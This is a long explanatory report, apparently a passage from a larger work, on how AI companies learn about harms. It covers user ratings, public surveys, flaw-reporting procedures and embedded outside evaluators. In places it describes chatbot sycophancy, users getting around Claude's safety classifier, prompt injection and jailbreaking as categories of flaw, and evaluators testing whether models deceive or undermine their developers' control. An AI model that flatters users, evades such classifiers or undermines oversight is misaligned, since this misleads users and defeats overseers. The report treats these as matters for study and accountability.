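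Real ratings follow a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude by whether they could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

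They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs because of the chatbot. Ratings were well below average where users had acted on the chatbot's advice, often because they regretted it, for example after sending a message it had written for them. Ratings can therefore reveal harms that users recognise but mislead a developer about the rest.

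The evidence is limited because the classifier makes mistakes and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Sharma and colleagues also found conversations in which Claude called people in users' lives "toxic" or "narcissistic", and those people could not rate the responses.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In the postmortem, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality faults, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy tests to its launch process and announce even small updates. "In some cases" it would add an opt-in "alpha" phase so that users could give direct feedback before a release. Volunteers can explain what bothers them, which they cannot do by clicking a rating button, but people who sign up to test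 a chatbot may not resemble those most at risk from it.

OpenAI followed through most clearly on sycophancy tests. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The test score is weaker evidence than the A/B results because OpenAI had trained the model on a similar score. The A/B results come from real conversations, although OpenAI called them preliminary.

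In October 2025, Common Sense Media, a US non-profit, and psychiatrists at Stanford University also found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The same month, OpenAI released an update it had worked on with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports a 65–80% reduction in responses that fell short of its standards for users in distress, and introduces a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

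In 2026 OpenAI described two ways of learning from real conversations without counting clicks. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses AI models to find faults from the way users respond. This should work best when users notice the error, and less well when they are grateful for a false belief.

The other method, deployment simulation, does not depend on the user's reaction. Before a release, OpenAI replays past conversations with the new model and checks its answers for 20 kinds of bad behaviour and for problems outside that list. It analysed about 1.3 million conversations from users who allow the company to use their data to improve its models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports a test on GPT-5.4. For behaviours whose frequency changed by at least half after release, the simulation correctly predicted the direction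 of the change 92% of the time. Tests built from deliberately difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

Such a replay could have exposed HH's flattery before any user saw it, if someone had treated flattery as a fault. Replay is less suited to detecting harms that build up over weeks, because the users in the old conversations were responding to a different model. By September 2026 OpenAI was also applying the method to coding. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra.

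### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Many were distraught, and one student told Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying users had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

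The protesters had several reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days that August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. Others resented losing the choice of model, including one who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

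In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used an AI model to classify them. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an emotional bond, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 29% users' rights. A post could count towards two categories. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found attachment in 78% of 74 Japanese posts but 38% of 76 English ones, so attachment may also vary between countries.

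These studies explain why people protested, but not how many users agreed with them. The posts Lai studied came from 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270, which averaged about ten posts each. People who were glad to see GPT-4o go had little reason to use the hashtag.

OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That would be about 800,000 people if the percentage referred to the 800 million who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025. They had two weeks' notice, whereas Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* had argued after the first removal that users deserved at least several months. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused OpenAI of breaking its promise of "plenty of notice". *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building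 DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users tried to build their own versions. Developers could still use an older version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid interface, but according to Wu, the company withdrew the later version there on 17 February.

When users protested, OpenAI also had commercial reasons to make ChatGPT warmer. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December Altman asked employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues report that he thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of that approach.

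OpenAI now lets users choose a style, such as "friendly" or "candid", and adjust ChatGPT's warmth. This serves people who valued GPT-4o's manner without imposing it on those who found it cloying. But a user who is losing touch with reality may choose the friendliest setting and be happy with it, so OpenAI still has to check separately whether the answers people like harm them.

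## How Anthropic and OpenAI survey and interview the public

When a user clicks thumbs-up, OpenAI learns that the user liked an answer but not why, and it learns nothing about people who never use ChatGPT. So OpenAI and Anthropic have also asked large numbers of people which rules a chatbot should follow, which answers they prefer, and what they hope for and fear from AI. Anthropic also sorts users' conversations by topic to learn how people use Claude.

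### Rules from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes the sample as roughly representative of US adults by age, gender, income and geography. Participants could vote on existing rules or add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

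Participants voted through Polis, open-source software that groups people with similar voting patterns. Here it found two groups, which agreed on most statements. To choose rules that both groups could accept, the researchers scored each rule by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. Suppose one group has 800 members and the other 200. A rule backed by 90% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one has 78% support overall, but scores only 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. A rule backed by 70% of each group scores 0.49, although fewer people support it overall. The score stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also removes the rules on which the groups disagree most, so the public gives the developer little guidance on the most disputed subjects.

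Anthropic then used the rules to train a model. In its "constitutional" method, a model judges and revises its own answers against a written list of principles, and the company trains it on the results. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) compared a model trained on the public's list with one trained on Anthropic's. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics and did equally well in language and mathematics. Public rules therefore need not make a model less capable, but a bias test cannot show whether fewer people would be harmed.

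The model trained on the public's principles was a research experiment. Anthropic reported one change to its product from this work in its Claude 3 model card (2024), a new principle on respect for disability rights.

### How OpenAI compared its rules with people's preferences

OpenAI started with rules it had already written, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. They did not read the Model Spec. Each person saw between 5 and 20 invented prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and gave reasons.

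OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed with it most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is weaker evidence of support for the rules than it looks, because OpenAI had previously trained the model on human preference data. That training, rather than the Model Spec, might explain the agreement.

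OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In one, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes. In the other, an AI model proposed changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer to people's. The researcher inferred that people would want ChatGPT to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy and existing product plans.

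One change OpenAI adopted clarified a rule on political content. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces the old and new wording. The Model Spec had allowed "general" persuasive political content, and the new version allows such content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, politician or party. Many participants wanted political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI rejected this because it could enable individual targeting on a large scale. Many also wanted ChatGPT to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but postponed the change until it had worked out safeguards.

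The decision on political targeting is easy to defend, because participants judged one answer at a time and nobody can see the effect of millions of tailored messages by reading one. But OpenAI did not consult the participants again on its final proposals, and they might have changed their minds after hearing its reasons.

The same participants had also written and rated criteria for a good answer. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) collected about 15,000 usable criteria for 986 prompts. In a test of these criteria, 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores on the crowd's criteria, an individual preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores predicted the group's average ranking better, matching it in about 75% of comparisons.

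Averaging can also remove minority views. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted no moral or religious commentary, while another wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context. The researchers' shorter list of highly rated, compatible criteria contains neither request. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that these shorter lists often reflect the dominant views among participants.

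### Interviews with 80,508 Claude users

In December 2025 Anthropic spent a week inviting everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk to Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that conducts interviews. Anthropic had first tried the tool on 1,250 professionals. This time 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*.

The interviewer asked everyone the same main questions and adapted its follow-ups to the answers. It asked what people would have AI do if they could "wave a magic wand", whether AI had ever taken a step towards that vision, and how AI might develop in ways that conflicted with their values. Claude then classified the answers.

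About 81% said AI had taken a step towards what they wanted. When asked about concerns, 27% mentioned unreliability, and 22% each mentioned jobs and the economy, and the loss of human autonomy. For five harms, Anthropic also counted mentions anywhere in the interview and separated people who had seen the harm themselves from those who only expected it:

| Harm | Had seen it | Expected it |
|---|---:|---:|
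| Bad decisions because AI is unreliable | 29% | 8% |
| Time savings that prove illusory | 17% | 1% |
| Weaker thinking skills | 8% | 9% |
| Emotional dependence | 5% | 7% |
| Loss of work or income | 4% | 14% |

These figures help a developer decide which harms to investigate, but they don't measure how likely those harms are. The 29% is a share of people, and it doesn't show how many conversations they had or how many went wrong. The figures also don't measure how severe the harms are, since a false citation and a mistaken diagnosis would both count as unreliability.

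Interviews can uncover harms that ratings miss, because people may not recognise a harm until after they have given a rating. One American user said Claude had reinforced a distorted view of their family and "should have been more critical of me". A South Korean user lost a friend after confiding in Claude instead of the friend during a strained period.

Anthropic acknowledges that asking people about their hopes before their concerns may have made the answers more positive. It reports using the interviews to plan more research, including a study of whether Claude improves users' wellbeing over time, but does not name any change to Claude or to a policy that resulted from the interviews.

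### Why a large sample of users can mislead

Many people affected by AI do not use the product of the company conducting the interviews. A technical support specialist in the United States told Anthropic's interviewer that their employer had laid them off to replace them with an AI system. Anthropic heard this only because the specialist had a Claude account.

Another Anthropic survey shows that including non-users changes the results. For the first Anthropic Public Record, the polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Anthropic (2026) reports that 64% were worried about AI causing job losses. The figure was 54% among people who used AI at work every day and 70% among those who did not use AI.

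A survey of daily users alone would therefore have underestimated the public's concern by 10 percentage points, and a larger sample would not have corrected the error. The margin of error is about 0.35 points for a random sample of 80,508 people and about 3 points for a random sample of 1,000, so even the smaller random sample would usually come closer to the truth than a survey of 80,508 daily users.

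The Public Record drew its respondents from YouGov's online panel, so it missed people who are not online. Weighting made the sample match the population by state, age, gender, education and race, but people who join survey panels may still differ from other people in their interest in technology. The results also depend on Anthropic's definition of worry, which included everyone who was at least "somewhat worried".

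### Why fears and preferences do not measure harm

The surveys mostly asked about values, hopes and fears, whereas an organisation following NIST's MAP 5.1 has to estimate how often harms occur and how bad they are. People's fears can be a poor guide to who is exposed. In the Public Record, 56% of Americans worried that AI would leave people unable to think for themselves (cognitive dependency). About a fifth of those who were worried said that losing access to AI tomorrow would significantly disrupt their lives, compared with about a third of the 44% who were not worried.

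Roughly 11 in every 100 Americans relied heavily on AI and worried about dependency, while 15 relied heavily on it without worrying. Heavy reliance is not necessarily harmful, but a company that looked for dependency only among worried people would miss more than half of the heavy users.

What people say they want can also differ from what they do. For most of the 14 workplace tasks in the survey, a majority of Americans did not want AI involved in their own jobs. Yet a 2026 study of Claude's conversations found that people bring it a great deal of serious work.

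### How clustering reveals unexpected uses

That study used Clio, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 and later renamed Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, set out to analyse large numbers of conversations without letting staff read them. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains how the tool works:

1. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers a researcher's question about each, such as "what task is the user working on?"
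2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers, and sorts them into clusters.
3. Claude writes a name and description for each cluster.
4. The system drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts. Researchers see only the descriptions and totals.

The topics come from the conversations rather than from a prepared list, so researchers can find uses they had not thought to ask about. Tamkin and colleagues found that elder care came up unusually often in Japanese-language conversations. According to *What LLM Users Want*, the tool also showed that many users had got around Claude's safety classifier to engage in sexual role-play. Few of them would have volunteered this in a survey. Other clusters contained harmless conversations that the classifier had flagged by mistake.

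In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies, each using about 250,000 conversations: a laboratory at Stanford University, another at the University of Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep consequential tasks for themselves, meaning tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. Anthropic (2026) reports that the Stanford group found people gave Claude such tasks in more than half of conversations. Claude users have already chosen to use AI, so this finding does not mean that Americans misreport their preferences. But a developer relying on the earlier research would have underestimated how much of Claude's use could cause serious harm.

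Clusters are much less reliable as a measure of how common a harm is. If researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even when nothing went wrong. It can also exaggerate, for example by describing ordinary agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to measure frequency with fixed categories and to use open-ended clusters to understand what each category contains.

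The privacy protections make rare harms particularly hard to find. In the pharmacy example, a wrong dose made a child ill in 2 of every 100,000 conversations about doses. Even if all 250,000 conversations in a sample were about doses, only about five would involve such an illness, and the system would probably drop such a small cluster or merge it with others. Privacy testers at Imperial College London linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, although they could not identify any users. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially, which will hide more of the rare events.

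The outside studies also excluded Anthropic's business customers and the companies that build their own services on Claude. A pharmacy with a chatbot built on Claude would usually be in the second group, so the studies would have missed the pharmacy's customers.

### Who decides what to do with the answers

Participants in these exercises have had little power over the results. Anthropic and OpenAI chose the questions and the methods of analysis, and OpenAI's staff decided which of the crowd's proposals to accept. For an earlier study, *Going Public* (2023), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 12 industry practitioners and other experts about public participation in commercial AI laboratories. They found that this work was expensive and scattered across companies, and that it gave participants no decision-making power.

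Both companies have made their work easier to check. OpenAI published its survey data and explained why it had not adopted two popular proposals. Anthropic released the cluster data from the outside studies, and its agreements allow the researchers to publish findings that embarrass the company. However, Anthropic chose the three groups itself, from those it already had a relationship with.

*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024), by Harini Suresh and colleagues, argues that a general-purpose model has too many uses for affected communities to meaningfully shape all of them. Adding participants would not solve this problem. The paper recommends consulting people about a particular field, such as clinical care, or a particular application. Amsterdam's welfare recipients could object to individual data points because they knew which decision the model would inform, whereas OpenAI's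 participants had to judge answers to invented users. But a hospital that buys a model usually cannot change how the developer trained it, so its patients' feedback still has to reach the developer.

Whether companies repeat these exercises also matters, because a single survey cannot show whether anything has improved.

| Exercise | Participants | Repetition | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
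| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | One-off | One new principle for Claude 3 |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Earlier pilots, then a follow-up published in 2026 | Changes to the Model Spec, including on political content |
| Anthropic's large interview study, 2025 | 80,508 Claude users | Tool reused, but not the full study | Plans for more research |
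| Anthropic Public Record, 2025 | 51,993 Americans | First of a planned series | No specific change |
| Clio, now Anthropic Insights, since 2024 | None (analyses conversations) | Continuing | Better detection of misuse |

The follow-up to OpenAI's survey tested a way of scoring answers, but participants were not asked whether the revised rules were better. OpenAI had also run pilot studies with about 1,000 people before updating the Model Spec in February 2025. It used some of their suggestions but acknowledged that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

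In July 2026 Anthropic invited anyone to submit questions about AI's effects on jobs, families and society. In *Inviting hard questions* (2026), the company promises to report publicly what it does in response and where it falls short. Because people choose whether to write in, the number of questions on a subject will not show how widely the public shares the concern. But if Anthropic keeps its promise, outsiders can compare what people asked with what the company did.

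## How outside researchers and evaluators report flaws to AI companies

Outside researchers can tell a company about problems that its surveys don't ask about. They usually do so in a flaw report, but many companies have no procedure for handling one. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also began letting a few outside evaluators work inside their companies, where they can examine models and records that the public never sees.

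### How companies handle ordinary software flaws

AI companies took their flaw-reporting procedures from software security. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a security flaw tells the company privately and gives it time to fix the flaw before either publishes the details. This keeps attackers from learning about the flaw while users are still exposed.

OpenAI (2025) describes how it handles reports of security flaws in its own products. It aims to acknowledge a report within three business days. Its security team then checks that the flaw is real, judges how serious it is, and may ask the researcher for more information. Both sides keep the details private while engineers work on a fix, and then agree on when to publish. For important flaws in software it distributes, OpenAI also assigns a number in CVE, a public list of known security flaws, so that everyone who uses the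 software can refer to the flaw by the same number.

Software security also has organisations that pass on reports of flaws. When OpenAI finds a flaw in someone else's software and the owner does not agree to disclosure, OpenAI may in some cases inform a body such as CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

Many companies offer bug bounties, which are payments for valid reports of flaws. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) cite research showing that bounties bring in more reports, often for less than the company would spend finding the flaws itself. They also cite studies in which researchers complained of slow replies and disputes over how serious a flaw was.

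### Why AI flaws fit this system badly

Suppose a researcher notices that a pharmacy's chatbot confuses two strengths of the same syrup. The error may come from the developer's model, the pharmacy's instructions to it, or a product list from a third company. The researcher cannot tell which from outside, and so does not know whom to contact.

If the model is at fault, other businesses that use it probably have the same problem, and rival models trained on similar data may have it too. Reporting the flaw to one company doesn't protect the other companies' customers. If the flaw can be exploited, publishing it once that company has fixed it could even harm those customers. Piao and colleagues describe a case in which researchers reported the same weakness to several companies with language models. The researchers received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the weakness at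 the time.

A wrong dose in a model's answer is also not a security flaw, because nobody has broken into a system. OpenAI's security policy excludes problems with a model's "behavior or content", including false statements, which have separate reporting channels.

Flaws in AI models are also harder to fix than bugs in ordinary software, where a programmer can correct a faulty line of code and confirm that the error has gone. Retraining a model may only make the error rarer. Because a model's answers vary, the company's staff may try the researcher's question, get a correct answer and close the report.

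According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), people who find flaws have tended either to email the developer and hear nothing more, or to shame it on social media. Shaming worked quickly against GPT-4o's flattery, but thousands of people could see that flaw and laugh at it. A rare error about children's medicine would probably attract much less attention.

### A standard report and a central clearing house

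*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors, proposes a system for reporting AI flaws. Longpre and co-author Appel summarise the proposal in a shorter article, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

The proposal starts with a standard form, which some software would partly fill in automatically. The form asks for the system involved, timestamps, a description of the flaw, instructions for reproducing it, the policies it violates, and tags that help the company set priorities. If the flaw is in a model's answers, the researcher should also measure how often it appears. An invented report on a harmless error might look like this:

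| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Recipe Helper 2.1, a cooking assistant built on a model called M |
| Timestamps | Found 3 March 2026, 10:15 UTC; tests finished 4 March 2026, 16:40 UTC |
| Description | The assistant treats an Australian tablespoon as 15 ml, but it is 20 ml |
| How to reproduce | In a new conversation, ask how many millilitres are in three tablespoons in an Australian recipe. The correct answer is 60, and the faulty answer is 45 |
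| Policy violated | The developer's published aim that factual answers should be accurate |
| Tags | Factual error; units; low severity; may affect other models |
| Frequency | 62 wrong answers in 200 new conversations (31%) |

Because the researcher reports how often the error occurs, the company can't dismiss the flaw after getting one correct answer. Based on 200 conversations, the true error rate is probably between 25% and 38%. Only the company can find out how many people ask about Australian tablespoons. If 1,000 people ask each day, about 310 get a wrong answer at the measured rate of 31%. An organisation following NIST's MAP 5.1 would need both the error rate and the number of people who ask to estimate the likelihood of an impact.

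How much harm a flaw can do depends on where the model is used. A mix-up that might spoil a cake in a recipe could change a dose of medicine in a pharmacy's chatbot. The pharmacy therefore needs to hear about a flaw that a recipe company could reasonably fix later.

Researchers looking for flaws would have to avoid harming users, protect people's privacy, and report what they find responsibly.

In return, companies would promise a "safe harbour". Many companies' terms of service could be read as forbidding reverse engineering or automated data collection, so a researcher who used a script to hold those 200 conversations might break them. Under the proposed legal safe harbour, a company would take legal action only if it had evidence that the researcher had broken its rules for testing. A technical safe harbour would also protect the researcher's account from a punitive ban. Each company would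 still write its own rules and bind only itself, so a researcher testing the tablespoon question on four companies' models would need a promise from each.

Longpre and Appel also want developers to pay bounties for a wider range of flaws, including those that make a system unsafe or untrustworthy without creating a security vulnerability. Many companies offer only an email address for reports, but Longpre and Appel say each developer should have a reporting page where people can submit a flaw anonymously and keep talking to the company while it reproduces and fixes the problem.

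The most ambitious part of the proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to everyone who might need to act. For the tablespoon error, the recipients could include Recipe Helper, the developer of model M, other businesses that use M, and rival developers. The centre could also inform government agencies and, after a delay, the public. For sensitive flaws, it would set the length of the delay and handle companies' requests for more time.

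The centre would have to know which products contain which models, and companies often do not say. It would also hold a list of flaws that nobody had fixed, which hackers would want to steal. And it could deliver a report without being able to make a company act on it, so much of its influence would come from eventual publication. (Legal duties to report fall on companies, and cover only serious incidents.)

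In April 2025 the team was planning a prototype website for reports and discussing a trial of the centre with possible partners, according to Stanford HAI.

### What AI companies accept

Piao and colleagues examined how 264 companies with substantial AI products handled flaw reports. They took the companies from lists by Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for their policies by checking bounty platforms, searching the web and visiting the companies' sites.

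The study found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies, or 36%. About 40% paid bounties for reports, and 16% accepted reports without paying. The other 21 companies gave little more than a contact address. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that provide AI models, about half mentioned AI flaws and only 8% had no channel.

The researchers then recorded every kind of AI flaw that a policy explicitly accepted or excluded. There were 140 such mentions, 94 of them accepting a flaw and 46 excluding one. These are the counts for some of the main kinds:

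| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---:|---:|
| Access to data that should be private | 9 | 0 |
| Actions the user has no permission to take | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a company's model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions in material a model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

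Companies mostly accepted reports of flaws that threatened their systems, data or intellectual property, and were much less willing to accept reports that their AI systems gave bad answers. Under most of their policies, a researcher who found a way to read a pharmacy's customer records could expect the company to consider the report, but one who found that the pharmacy's AI system gave a wrong dose might not.

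Eight companies excluded flaws when the researcher could not show enough impact, seven excluded behaviour they considered normal for a model, and five excluded flaws that nobody could reproduce reliably. Google excluded jailbreaks partly because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That is a reasonable way to rank security threats, since the person affected has caused the problem deliberately, but it is a poor reason to ignore false answers. A parent who trusts a wrong medicine dose may also be the only person affected, but did not deliberately cause the error.

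Some companies, including Google, have a separate channel for abuse or safety problems, so an exclusion does not always mean that a company refuses reports about them. The study covers what companies wrote in their policies, not how they treated the reports they received. Companies were also changing these policies quickly. At least 20 made changes concerning AI in 2024, and more than 15 had done so, for the first time or again, by August 2025.

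About 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws included a safe harbour, a form of legal protection for researchers, compared with 18% of policies that did not mention them. Payment was less of an obstacle. Of the 33 bounty programmes that published prices for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents that involved 47 of the companies. Most of the incidents concerned harmful or false content, whereas the policies concentrated on technical weaknesses. Companies therefore learn least from bounties about the kind of failure that appears most often in public incident reports. The sample also left out businesses that only add a chatbot to their website, such as the pharmacy. A customer who notices a wrong dose would probably contact the pharmacy first.

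### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Researchers outside an AI company can usually test only what it offers to the public. For some years developers have also invited selected groups to test models before release, as OpenAI has done since GPT-4. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the finished model is too late, because staff may use a model inside the company long before its release. The risk also depends on how well the company monitors the model, which nobody can judge from the model alone. Apollo wanted evaluators to have the same access as employees.

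In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to such access, and Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator. The company said it cannot publish all its safety evidence because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it wants outsiders to examine that evidence and report their conclusions.

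Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can remove sensitive information from them (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and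 could not discuss.

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four have different tasks:

- Apollo Research is studying whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working there for four months.
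- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It also plans to test OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect faults such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and correct training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them.

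The published terms are detailed enough to compare three of the arrangements:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like", including internal tools | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records and staff | A few models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Publication | Risk assessments, with no company veto | Two reports | One report, with no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
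| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |

All three evaluators may say publicly whether redactions affected their conclusions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's general principles, which also give a developer time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This works like coordinated disclosure, except that the evaluator has signed an agreement and cannot simply go public if the company is slow.

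OpenAI's arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and the work they will do, but also concludes that the arrangements fall short of the promise. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

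The limits on talking to staff may matter most. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo Research, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. They also cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. They may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots", and complained that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

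The GPT-4o update illustrates her point, because staff raised the warnings before its launch, partly on Slack. Evaluators who could see only the test results might well have agreed with the decision to launch.

### Whether evaluators can be close and independent

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the shared research centre where it works also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

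Some outside evaluators are not paid for their work with AI companies, which makes financial conflicts of interest less of a problem. METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies supply access and computing. Transluce is also unpaid for its work at OpenAI. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

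Gyges's objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. OpenAI approves each Transluce employee who takes part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be tactful, even if nobody asks it to be.

METR saw evidence at Anthropic that evaluators without access could not have examined, and companies sometimes respond to evaluators' feedback. After METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it expected the company to revise the public version along the lines they had discussed. METR published both its original review and an updated one so that readers could see what had changed.

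Findings that depend on privileged access are harder for everyone else to check. Anyone can repeat the tablespoon test to see whether the researcher was right, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check the redacted evidence. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, so its independence matters more than that of a researcher who publishes a reproducible flaw.

Some of Transluce's terms reduce the need for trust. It will publish which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can also take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. But the ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious gap, since Apollo Research's main argument for embedding evaluators was that some of the worst risks arise before release.

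None of these arrangements would help the pharmacy's customers much. OpenAI's first assessments cover how models behave during training and inside the company, and METR's November report covered the speed of Anthropic's research. A parent who receives a wrong dose still depends on ordinary reporting channels, where companies are least willing to accept complaints about false answers.

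## How news reports become a public record of AI harm

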